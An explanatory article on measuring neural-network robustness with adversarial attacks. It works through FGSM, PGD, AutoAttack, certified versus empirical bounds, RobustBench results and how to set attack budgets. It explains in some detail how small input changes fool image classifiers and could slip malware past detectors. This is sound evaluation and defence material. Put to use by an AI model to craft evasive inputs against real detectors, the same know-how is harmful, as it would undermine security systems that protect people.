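# Testing neural network robustness with adversarial attacks: how to run the tests and what they can establish

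## Adversarial examples and the upper bound on robustness

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a search for a small change to an input that makes the network fail. The change might lead an image classifier to mislabel a photograph, or a malware scanner to pass a malicious file. To measure robustness, testers attack every input in a test set and report the share on which the network still gives the right answer. A better search may make the network fail on more of the same inputs, so its real robustness on that test set can be lower than the reported figure but not higher.

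Random testing is a poor substitute for deliberately searching for failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the example of a system that fails on one random variation in a billion. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while an attacker searching deliberately may find one in seconds.

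### A classifier, its loss and its gradient

A classifier takes an input x, which for an image is a list of pixel values, and computes a score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and the classifier's answer, C(x), is the class with the largest number.

The loss measures how wrong the network's answer is. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. At p = 0.99 the loss is about 0.01, and at p = 0.01 it is about 4.6. During training, a developer computes how the loss responds to each of the network's weights and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker can do the same calculation for the input, keeping the weights fixed. The result is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the loss rises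 as each pixel's value increases.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step. They moved every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up where the gradient was positive and down where it was negative:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Their target was GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet categories. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, its label for one photograph changed from "panda" to "gibbon". The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture, and a human viewer cannot notice the change to the image.

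Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect of such small changes to the number of pixels. Suppose a weighted sum has 150,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If every pixel changes by 0.007 in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,000 = 10.5. If the pixels change by the same amount in random directions, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical shift is about 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though not weighted sums, behave linearly enough for the same effect to appear. Most modern attacks adjust the pixels in many such steps, from several starting points, and combine this with other kinds of search.

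### What the attacker may do

An adversarial example is an input changed within stated limits so that the model gives a wrong or forbidden output. The limits come from the threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to know and want, and what they can access and may change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, sorts attacks along similar lines. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a panda with one of a gibbon.

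An attacker may aim for any wrong label or for one particular label. For a malware detector, the only error that matters may be labelling malicious software as harmless. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that the attacker knows how any defence works, and to run adaptive attacks, which an expert designs or modifies for the specific defence being tested.

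That leaves the size of the change. The perturbation limit, ε, is the largest allowed distance between the original and the changed input, and the distance needs a norm, a rule for measuring it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in common use:

- L0 counts the pixels that differ.
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance: square every change, add up the squares, take the root.
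- L∞ is the largest change to any single value.

The choice of norm greatly affects the measured size of a perturbation. In a grey image of 10,000 pixels with values from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white gives L0, L2 and L∞ distances of 1. Shifting every pixel by 0.01 also gives an L2 distance of 1, but the L0 distance is 10,000 and the L∞ distance is only 0.01. So "robust at ε = 0.5" has no definite meaning unless the norm and the scale of the pixel values are specified. The minimal adversarial distance, from an input to its nearest adversarial example, also depends on the norm.

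Carlini and Wagner concede that no norm matches human perception perfectly, and real attackers have no reason to stay within a norm bound. Someone who disguises malware needs the file to keep working and may not care how many bytes change. Carlini and colleagues still defend the norms because they make robustness well defined. They add that a network that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too, but that resisting norm-bounded changes does not show it will resist realistic ones.

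### Robust accuracy as a worst case

Fix a set of N test inputs with their correct labels. For input number i, let tᵢ = 1 if the classifier gives the correct label yᵢ at every allowed input x′, meaning every x′ within distance ε of xᵢ. If even one allowed x′ gets another label, tᵢ = 0. True robust accuracy is the average:

true robust accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ tᵢ, where tᵢ = min over all allowed x′ of [C(x′) = yᵢ]

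The square bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 when it is false. The allowed inputs include the unchanged input, which is at distance zero. An input that the network misclassifies without any change therefore counts as a failure, so true robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, the share of unchanged inputs that the network classifies correctly.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) frames the same idea as finding the change with the greatest loss within a precisely specified set of changes. Attacks use the loss because it has a slope to follow, while the bracket above only jumps between 1 and 0. However, the goal is a wrong label, and a change that increases the loss does not always produce one.

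A tester can estimate ordinary accuracy by averaging results over a few hundred sampled inputs, but this method doesn't work for finding the minimum over all allowed versions of an image. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, and each image has 3,072 values. With an L∞ limit of 8 steps out of 255, each value can take up to 17 levels, which allows up to about 10^3,780 versions of a single image. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) call the exact check computationally intractable in general and conclude that testers must accept an upper bound on robustness.

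### Why the attack figure is an upper bound

For each input xᵢ, an attack runs the classifier on a limited number of allowed changes. Let eᵢ = 1 if the classifier is right on the original and on everything the attack tried, and 0 otherwise. If tᵢ = 1, the classifier is right on every allowed input, including those the attack tried, so eᵢ = 1. Hence tᵢ ≤ eᵢ. The two can differ because the attack may have missed an adversarial example, in which case eᵢ = 1 but tᵢ = 0.

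Certification approaches from the other side. A certification method tries to prove that no allowed change alters the label, usually by bounding the network's scores over the whole allowed region at once. Let cᵢ = 1 if the proof succeeds for the correct label. A valid proof guarantees tᵢ = 1, so cᵢ ≤ tᵢ. A failed proof settles nothing, since the bounds may simply have been too loose. Adding up over all inputs and dividing by N gives

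certified robust accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

Certified robust accuracy is the share of inputs proved to be classified correctly under every perturbation within ε, and empirical robust accuracy is the share that the network still classifies correctly after the tester's attacks. True robust accuracy lies between them, however weak the attacks are. An attack that does nothing still gives a valid upper bound, which is clean accuracy. The bounds are guaranteed only if all three figures refer to the same model, inputs, norm and ε, the proofs are correct, and every counted success stays within ε. If a tester counts a success slightly beyond ε, the empirical figure can fall below the true one.

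Suppose a network classifies nine of ten inputs correctly, and an attack breaks four of those nine. The network then fails on at least five inputs, including the one it already misclassified, so its true robust accuracy is at most 5/10. The attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal, is 4/9 if the tester attacked only the nine, and 4/10 if the denominator is the whole set. Subtracting these rates from 1 gives 56% and 60%, not the correct bound of 50%, which is why a success rate needs its denominator stated. If a proof also shows that the network is robust on three of the five surviving inputs, true robust accuracy is between 3/10 and 5/10. For the other two, the tester has only a null result, an attack run that found no adversarial example, and the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was.

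The interval can be narrow or very wide on real networks. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports both ends of the interval for a CIFAR-10 network built for certification, which has a clean accuracy of 81.1%. The empirical figures come from AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks.

| L2 limit (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Certified | Empirical | Gap in points |
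|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 |

At the largest limit, more than a fifth of the test images have neither a proof nor a known adversarial example. The paper takes the certified figures being lower than the empirical ones as a sign that its certificates are correct. This is weak evidence, because although a certified figure above the empirical one would have revealed a mistake, a faulty proof can easily go unnoticed when the two figures are 22 points apart.

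*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack, reports much tighter bounds for one network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The verified lower bound was 93.32%. The network's developers had reported 96.38% after their own attacks, and AutoAttack lowered this to 93.96%. This narrowed the interval from about three percentage points to 0.64, with no change to the network.

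Better proofs can also narrow the gap by raising the lower bound. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and colleagues (2026) combined two certification methods on an MNIST network and raised the certified share from 22% to 36%, against an upper bound of 48%. Terms differ between papers, and this one uses "empirical robust accuracy" for the certified share, the opposite of the more common usage followed above.

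### Combining attacks input by input

Testers normally run more than one attack, and they get the tightest upper bound by counting an input as a failure if any attack breaks it. In the ten-input example, suppose a second attack breaks three of the nine correctly classified inputs, two of which the first attack had already broken. Together the attacks break five inputs, and with the initial error that makes six failures and an upper bound of 4/10. Reporting only the more damaging attack gives 5/10, while the second attack alone gives 6/10. Averaging the two scores gives 5.5/10, which is worse than running only the first attack because it makes the network look more robust after more testing.

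The last count follows the per-input worst-case rule: an input survives only if it survives every attack. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, named the practice attack bundling, and Carlini and colleagues put it in their checklist. As a formula,

empirical robust accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ min over all attacks a of [C(a(xᵢ)) = yᵢ]

with the unchanged input included as an attack that does nothing. Under this rule another attack can only lower the figure or leave it where it is, because a minimum over a longer list cannot rise. The figure for the single most damaging attack cannot rise either, and it remains a valid upper bound, but it can be arbitrarily loose. Goodfellow gives the extreme case of n inputs and n attacks, where each attack breaks one input and no two break the same one. Every attack on its own shows an error rate of 1/n, close to zero for large n, while the bundle shows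 100%.

Real differences are smaller, though not always negligible. For one CIFAR-10 defence, Croce and Hein found a robust accuracy of 20.44% under the most damaging single attack and 18.50% under the whole bundle. The defence's developers had reported 52.4%. The same test shows why a bundle should include different kinds of attack. One gradient-based attack did not reduce accuracy from its clean value of 79.28%, while the most damaging attack used random search and no gradients. Carlini and colleagues treat a gradient-free attack outperforming a gradient-based one as strong evidence of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead or stall an attack even though adversarial examples exist.

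The same rule applies to restarts. A restart is a fresh run of the same attack on the same input from another starting point, and Goodfellow counts n restarts as n attacks. The number of restarts a tester can run is limited by the attack budget, which is the computation, model queries, restarts, attempts or expert time given to the attack. Bundling assumes an attacker who can try many changes and keep the best, which is realistic for anyone with a copy of the model. If the model's output is partly random, a change that worked once may fail on the next call, and Goodfellow suggests choosing the change that does best on average over repeated calls.

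### Conformity assessment and its documents

Companies and regulators encounter these figures in conformity assessment, which establishes whether a product meets specified requirements. A conformity claim states that it does, with evidence that an assessor can check. The documents that assessors consult differ in status. ISO, the international standards body, says that a technical report is there "to inform rather than specify requirements", so a product cannot conform to one. Part 1 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) is such a report and offers only background on existing methods. A draft standard may contain the wording of future requirements, but that wording can still change. The draft of part 3, on statistical methods, is dated December 2025, and its cover states that nobody may refer to it as an International Standard.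 Voting on it closed in April 2026. A published standard, such as part 2, on formal methods, has a settled text that a contract or a conformity claim can cite, but its use is voluntary until a law or a contract makes it binding. Vassilev and colleagues state that NIST's taxonomy, which falls outside these three categories, is voluntary guidance without the force of law.

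## The gradient-based and ensemble attacks used for measurement

Most published robustness figures come from attacks that follow the gradient of the loss. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda photograph. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind. AutoAttack combines two improved versions of PGD with two attacks that search differently.

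### One step of FGSM and one step of PGD

FGSM moves every input value by ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Take a classifier with two features, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the score

s = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.3

The classifier assigns class A when the score s is positive and class B otherwise. The input (0.5, 0.5) belongs to class A and has a score of 0.2, so it is correctly classified. The cross-entropy loss for this input is log(1 + e^(−s)), and its gradient is (−0.90, 0.45), so decreasing x₁ and increasing x₂ raises the loss. With an L∞ limit of ε = 0.1, FGSM moves the input to (0.4, 0.6), where the score is 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.1 and the predicted class changes to B.

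On a linear classifier like this one, FGSM always finds the worst allowed input. The score can fall by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, and FGSM lowers it by that full amount. At ε = 0.05 the score could fall by at most 0.15 and would stay positive, so the attack's failure would prove that no adversarial example exists at that ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

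In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, so a direction that raises the loss at x may lower it further away. PGD therefore takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π[ x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x⁽ᵗ⁾) ]

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which replaces any point outside the limits with the nearest allowed one. Under an L∞ limit, Π clips each pixel value to within ε of its original value and to the valid pixel range. Under an L2 limit, testers usually replace the sign of the gradient with the gradient divided by its L2 norm.

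PGD often starts from a random allowed point. Suppose it starts at (0.43, 0.47) in the example, where the score is 0.09, with α = 0.05. The gradient has the same signs as before, so the step leads to (0.38, 0.52). The first value is now 0.12 from the original, which is too far, so the projection moves it back to 0.40. At (0.40, 0.52) the score is −0.02 and the classifier outputs B. Two more steps would bring PGD to (0.4, 0.6), which FGSM reached in one step. The extra steps don't help on a linear classifier, but on a deep network they let the attack follow the gradient as it changes direction.

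*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* made PGD the default test. In one of its experiments, PGD runs from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images ended at tightly clustered losses, with no outliers. The paper conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD. The evidence came from networks with ordinary training and networks with adversarial training, a defence that trains the network on adversarial examples, in this case ones generated by PGD. Other defences turned out to be a harder test for PGD.

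### Why a fixed step and the cross-entropy loss can fail

With a large step size, an attack can jump back and forth over a peak in the loss. With a small one, it can run out of iterations before reaching a peak or settle on the nearest low one. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss levelled off after a few iterations except at very small step sizes, which gave no better results in the end. The best step size also varied between networks. A large number of iterations is therefore weak evidence that an attack was strong.

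Auto-PGD, a replacement for PGD, adjusts the step size as it runs, so the tester chooses only the number of iterations. The step size starts at 2ε, wide enough to carry a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other, and is reviewed at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 iterations, these fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Auto-PGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the previous checkpoint left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best input so far. Every move is a weighted mix of the new step (75%) and the previous move (25%), which keeps the large early steps from swinging back and forth.

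With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient can also become so small that it rounds to zero. Multiplying the two-feature classifier's score by 1,000 doesn't change its answers, which depend only on the score's sign. But the score at (0.5, 0.5) becomes 200, and the gradient contains the factor 1/(1 + e^200), or about 10^−87. Single-precision arithmetic, which most neural networks use, rounds this factor to zero. FGSM then has no direction to move in and returns the original input. The tester records that the input survived the attack, although the classifier still gets (0.4, 0.6) wrong.

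The scale of a network's logits can affect how well an attack with the cross-entropy loss works. In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 defence had a clean accuracy of 81.30%, and Auto-PGD with this loss lowered it only to 79.67%. Dividing the network's logits by a constant left its predictions unchanged but made plain PGD with the same loss far more effective.

Dividing the logits by hand requires the tester to notice the problem first. Croce and Hein instead built the correction into a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

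DLR = −(z_correct − z_rival) / (z_first − z_third)

The DLR loss is the negative of a ratio. The numerator is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the wrong classes, and the denominator is the largest logit overall minus the third largest. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the next two classes have 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 gives −2,000/4,000, which is still −0.5. The loss is positive exactly when a wrong class has the highest logit. An earlier loss by Carlini and Wagner uses only the numerator, with its sign reversed. It is positive in the same cases, but its magnitude grows with the scale of the logits. The DLR loss needs at least three classes, so it can't be used to test a malware detector with two outputs.

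Croce and Hein compared the attacks on 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness. They gave Auto-PGD the same budget as six versions of PGD, which used three step sizes, each with and without momentum. Lower figures mean a stronger attack. The PGD row gives the version that most often did best.

| Average robust accuracy | Cross-entropy loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, most successful fixed-step version | 54.84% | 50.47% |
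| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 48.53% |

On average, changing the loss mattered more than changing the step rule. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six PGD versions on 32 of the 43 networks. It lost mainly on defences where the extreme step of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that these defences distort the gradients, so that large jumps work better as a kind of random search.

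### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines the two forms of Auto-PGD with FAB and Square, two attacks that do not depend on a step size. Croce and Hein fixed every setting in advance and used the same settings for all datasets, networks and norms. For each attack, the last column below gives the largest gap in robust accuracy between that attack and the best single attack on the same model, across their 49 deterministic test models.

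| Component | What it searches for | Fixed settings | Largest gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | Any wrong label | 100 iterations, one run | 89 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR loss | Each of nine wrong labels in turn | 100 iterations per label | under 12 |
| FAB, targeted | The nearest input with each of nine wrong labels | 100 iterations per label | 59 |
| Square | Any wrong label, without gradients | 5,000 queries, one run | 70 |

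Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss needs the least computation of the components. It was also the strongest on classifiers with random elements, where an attack has to lower the correct class's score well beyond the point at which the prediction changes.

The second component, a targeted DLR attack, tries to make the model predict each of the nine wrong classes that scored highest on the original image, one at a time. This covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. Outside MNIST, the targeted attack gave a lower robust accuracy than an untargeted one in 35 of 36 comparisons, by up to 12.5 percentage points. Part of the difference may come from extra computation, since the targeted attack ran nine times per image and the untargeted one ran five times.

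*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which searches for the smallest change to an image that alters its predicted label. The attack succeeds on an image if that change is within ε. FAB uses gradients, but rescaling the logits does not affect its result, so it can succeed where the cross-entropy loss gives no useful gradient.

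The fourth attack, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), is a random search that needs only the network's score for each class. The L∞ version starts by covering the image with vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, that randomly shift the colour values up or down by ε. It then repeatedly picks a randomly placed square and sets each colour channel inside it to either +ε or −ε from the original. The attack keeps the change if it shrinks the correct class's lead over the next-highest class, and otherwise discards it. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, from 29 pixels wide to 4 with AutoAttack's settings on a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image. Because the search computes no gradients, misleading gradients cannot stall it. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares partly to suit the filters in convolutional networks, which process small patches of neighbouring pixels,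 so the method is less natural for inputs that are not images.

AutoAttack combines the results by the per-input worst-case rule. The attacks run one after another, and each skips the images that an earlier one has broken, which saves computation without changing the score. An image that none of the attacks breaks has gone through 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 queries.

### The 2020 re-evaluation of published defences

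In 2020 Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-test more than 50 models from papers at recent machine learning and computer vision conferences. They used the original networks where they could get them and otherwise retrained them with the developers' code. They tested each model at the ε its developers had used. They ran the attacks on the full test set, except for ImageNet, where they used 1,000 images.

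Forty-nine of the models were deterministic, meaning they always give the same answer to the same input. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of them. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models, and 30 points for eight of those. One MNIST defence fell from a reported 64.25% to zero, and one CIFAR-10 defence from 66.9% to 26.93%. The exception was a CIFAR-10 network with a reported 52.81%, for which AutoAttack found 52.84%. Its developers had already run a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, which took far more computation than AutoAttack.

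Croce and Hein also tested six randomised models, three of them at two values of ε, for a total of nine tests. For the other three models, they averaged 20 gradients at each step of Auto-PGD and left out FAB, because FAB stops so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness makes its adversarial examples fail. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the reported figure in all nine tests, by more than 10 percentage points in seven of them.

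The networks trained with PGD, following the method in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, held up much better. Their robust accuracy fell from 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.62% to 88.50% on MNIST. So the conjecture about PGD was nearly right for networks with adversarial training, though it failed badly for several other defences. Even on the MNIST network, the most damaging attack was Square, which doesn't use gradients and so falls outside the conjecture.

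These results cover only models from 2020 or earlier, and the models are not a random sample of the defences of that time, because some developers did not reply to Croce and Hein or could not supply a model. A few of the reported figures came from subsets of the test set, which can account for small differences but not for a drop of 30 points.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned this one-off comparison into a standing leaderboard. To make entries comparable, it set L∞ limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, with a separate L2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the developers' figures. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the leaderboard's standard tool.

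To enter the leaderboard, a model must generally have nonzero gradients with respect to its input, give the same output every time for the same input, and classify without running an optimisation loop. Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these conditions often only make gradient attacks harder, and that no standard test gives reliable results for them. Developers must also publish a paper on the method and share the trained network with the organisers, though not necessarily with the public. An entry without the network can be listed temporarily as unverified. These rules make the figures more trustworthy, but they exclude many defences that products may use, such as those that add random noise or clean up each image by optimisation. Croce and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias and plan to relax the conditions if reliable tests appear.

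AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of even admitted models, so the leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest robust accuracy found by any evaluation, and the organisers invite adaptive attacks from outside. They also flag a model if Square lowers its accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. When the benchmark paper appeared, the only flagged model was the CIFAR-10 defence for which random search had been the most damaging attack. Running Square 30 times instead of once reduced its robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

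The most recent overview of the top entries is *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026). It compares the clean accuracy of all 186 models from the four main tracks with that of networks without adversarial training.

| Track | Models | Clean accuracy of top entry | Robust accuracy of top entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
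| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

In 2021 the best CIFAR-10 entry on the leaderboard had a robust accuracy of 66.56% at 8/255. Bunzel found no model newer than 2024, so progress on the leaderboard has since stopped or moved elsewhere. The top entries also trade ordinary accuracy for robustness. The leading ImageNet model's accuracy on clean images is 12.2 percentage points lower than the best ordinary classifier's.

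All four leading models use the add-on from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which inserts operators into adversarially trained networks to suppress small variations of internal features around their mean. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raised the record from 73.71% to 75.28%. The operators could also weaken the gradients that three of AutoAttack's four components follow, and an AutoAttack score alone is not enough to determine how much of the 1.6-point gain comes from weaker gradients.

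A leaderboard rank is even weaker evidence of which training method is best. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) points out that entries differ in network architecture, training budget and the use of large synthetic datasets, so a difference in rank may not be due to the training method.

Scores from research papers are not always comparable with the leaderboard's, because some evaluations labelled AutoAttack use a reduced version. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, cut the iterations from 100 to 40 and used only 2,500 of the 10,000 test images. Its figures were about 0.5% above the leaderboard's. It isn't clear how much of that difference comes from the weaker attack, because the choice of images alone can easily move a robust accuracy near 70% by 0.8 points. A report that gives an AutoAttack figure should therefore state which components ran, with what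 settings and on how many images.

### Ensembles built automatically

Croce and Hein picked AutoAttack's components by hand. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) automated the choice with AutoAE, described in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*. AutoAE starts with an empty ensemble and a pool of candidate attacks, each available at eight iteration counts. In every round it adds the attack and iteration count that break the most additional images per iteration. It stops when no candidate breaks any new images or when the next addition would take the total above 1,000 iterations.

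Attacks are chosen this way because they overlap, so the more images an ensemble already breaks, the fewer a further attack can add. Liu and colleagues prove that under this condition the finished ensemble breaks at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as many images as the best possible ensemble from the same pool with the same number of iterations. The guarantee holds only for the network and images used to build the ensemble, and it does not extend to attacks outside the pool.

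Liu and colleagues therefore tested how well the ensembles work on other models. They built one for L∞ and one for L2, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and two older networks that ranked 49th and 14th on their leaderboards. The pool of candidate attacks contained both forms of Auto-PGD, FAB and several other gradient-based attacks, but not Square. They then ran the two ensembles unchanged on 45 of the top RobustBench models as of January 2022.

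The ensemble AutoAE built matched or lowered AutoAttack's robust accuracy figure on all 45 models, and on 29 it gave a lower figure than the best known from any attack. In 22 of those 29 cases the difference was less than 0.1 points, which on CIFAR-10 means fewer than ten images out of 10,000. The largest difference was 3.28 points, for a CIFAR-10 network whose robust accuracy fell from 67.68% to 64.40% under the L2 limit. Robust accuracy also fell on all five ImageNet models, by 0.18 to 1.44 points, although AutoAE did not use ImageNet to build the ensemble.

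Liu and colleagues also reported a result that is much harder to accept, a robust accuracy of 46.3% for the top CIFAR-10 model under an ensemble built specifically to attack it. Their general ensemble gave 66.53%. The specific ensemble combined four familiar gradient-based attacks and used 664 iterations in total. Closely related attacks had already been run on the same model, and all of them left its robust accuracy near 66.5%. A 20-point gap from a new combination of such similar attacks could be an error, and someone else would need to reproduce it before a tester relied on it.

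Even without that result, AutoAE provides mixed evidence about AutoAttack's reliability as a fixed test. For most of the leading models with adversarial training, a different set of gradient attacks changed the measured robust accuracy by only a few images, so AutoAttack was already close to the limit of what such attacks could find. But a tester could not have identified from AutoAttack's output the one network that would lose a further 3.28 points under AutoAE. If a requirement had set the minimum at 65%, that network would have passed with AutoAttack and failed with AutoAE. All 45 models also met RobustBench's conditions, so the close agreement is little evidence about the kinds of defence that the leaderboard excludes.

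Another weakness of a fixed test is that developers can tune their defences to it. Croce and colleagues give this as a reason for inviting adaptive attacks, and say they will replace AutoAttack if another attack without settings to tune consistently does better with a similar amount of computation. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

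## Setting iterations, restarts and compute budget

AutoAttack comes with fixed settings, but a tester who runs any other attack has to choose the number of iterations and restarts. To check whether this budget is too small, testers usually increase it and see whether robust accuracy falls.

### Robust accuracy against iterations

Carlini and colleagues advise testers to plot attack success against the number of iterations for at least a few inputs, adding iterations until the curve levels off. A quicker check is to double the iterations once and see whether the attack improves. As a rough guide, they say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at an L∞ limit of 8/255 generally converge in under 1,000 iterations. Black-box attacks can take more than 100,000 queries, and one white-box case needed a million iterations. They see little reason to stop at 100 iterations for the sake of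 realism, since few real attackers could run 100 but not 1,000.

The step size determines the minimum number of steps an attack needs. An attack with T steps of size α can move a pixel by at most T × α, and crossing the whole allowed range takes 2ε. *QShield* (2026), a study of networks that combine quantum and classical components, shows that library defaults can fall short of this. The defaults were ten steps of 2/255. On one dataset, each step was a sixteenth of ε, so the whole run could move a pixel by at most 10/16 of ε. For its stronger test, *QShield* used 100 steps with a total length of 2.5ε.

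Increasing the number of attack steps can greatly reduce a network's measured robustness. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 42 pretrained image networks attacked using PGD with a small L2 limit of 0.25, first with 10 steps and then with 200. For ViT-B/16, a widely used network, the share of correctly classified images that remained correctly classified under attack fell from 60.1% with 10 steps to 8.4% with 200. Seventeen of the 42 networks lost at least 20 percentage points, while one lost only 2.

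Survival at 10 steps did not predict the size of the later drop (rank correlation −0.006). A better predictor was how much more ten steps of PGD reduced the correct class's lead than one step did, scaled using the gradient at the original image (rank correlation 0.81). If a tester had enough compute to run the 200-step attack on only 11 of the networks, choosing them by this measure would find 11 of the 17 fragile ones, while choosing those with the best 10-step survival would find 5.

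Even 200 steps were too few for some images. Huang and colleagues reran the attack with 500 steps on five networks, and it succeeded on 97 of the 980 images they examined that had survived 200 steps. They expected the two budgets to give different results on all five networks, so the rate is probably lower on others. Increasing the steps from 10 to 200 did not reduce accuracy under attack for four networks built for robustness, although the perturbation limit of 0.25 was a mild test for them.

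For Auto-PGD, each point on the curve needs its own run because the attack's step sizes depend on the total number of iterations. Croce and Hein found that with more iterations, the loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. The result at iteration 100 of a 1,000-iteration run therefore understates the strength of a 100-iteration run.

A flat curve shows only that this attack, with these settings, has stopped finding new adversarial examples, and more may exist. For example, multiplying the two-feature classifier's score by a million makes its gradient vanish, as in the previous section, so PGD starting from (0.5, 0.5) never moves. Its curve stays flat for any number of iterations, even though an adversarial example exists.

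Severe gradient masking can also produce a flat curve of robust accuracy against attack steps, so a flat curve doesn't rule masking out, though developers sometimes read it that way. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports that robust accuracy barely changed between 100 and 1,000 steps of PGD and held up under restarts, and takes this as a sign that there was no gradient masking. The result is equally compatible with an attack that was stuck.

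### What restarts can and cannot find

Restarts help when an attack's success depends on its starting point. In the two-feature example, a random starting point within ε = 0.1 has a 1 in 16 chance of already being an adversarial example. PGD gets stuck from almost every other starting point, but 50 restarts would still find an adversarial example 96% of the time.

In general, if one run succeeds on an image with probability p, then n independent runs find at least one adversarial example with probability

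1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 5% and n = 50, this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

| Chance of success per run | 10 restarts | 50 restarts | 1,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the bottom row, masking stops the attack from every starting point, so no number of restarts will help and the tester needs a different attack.

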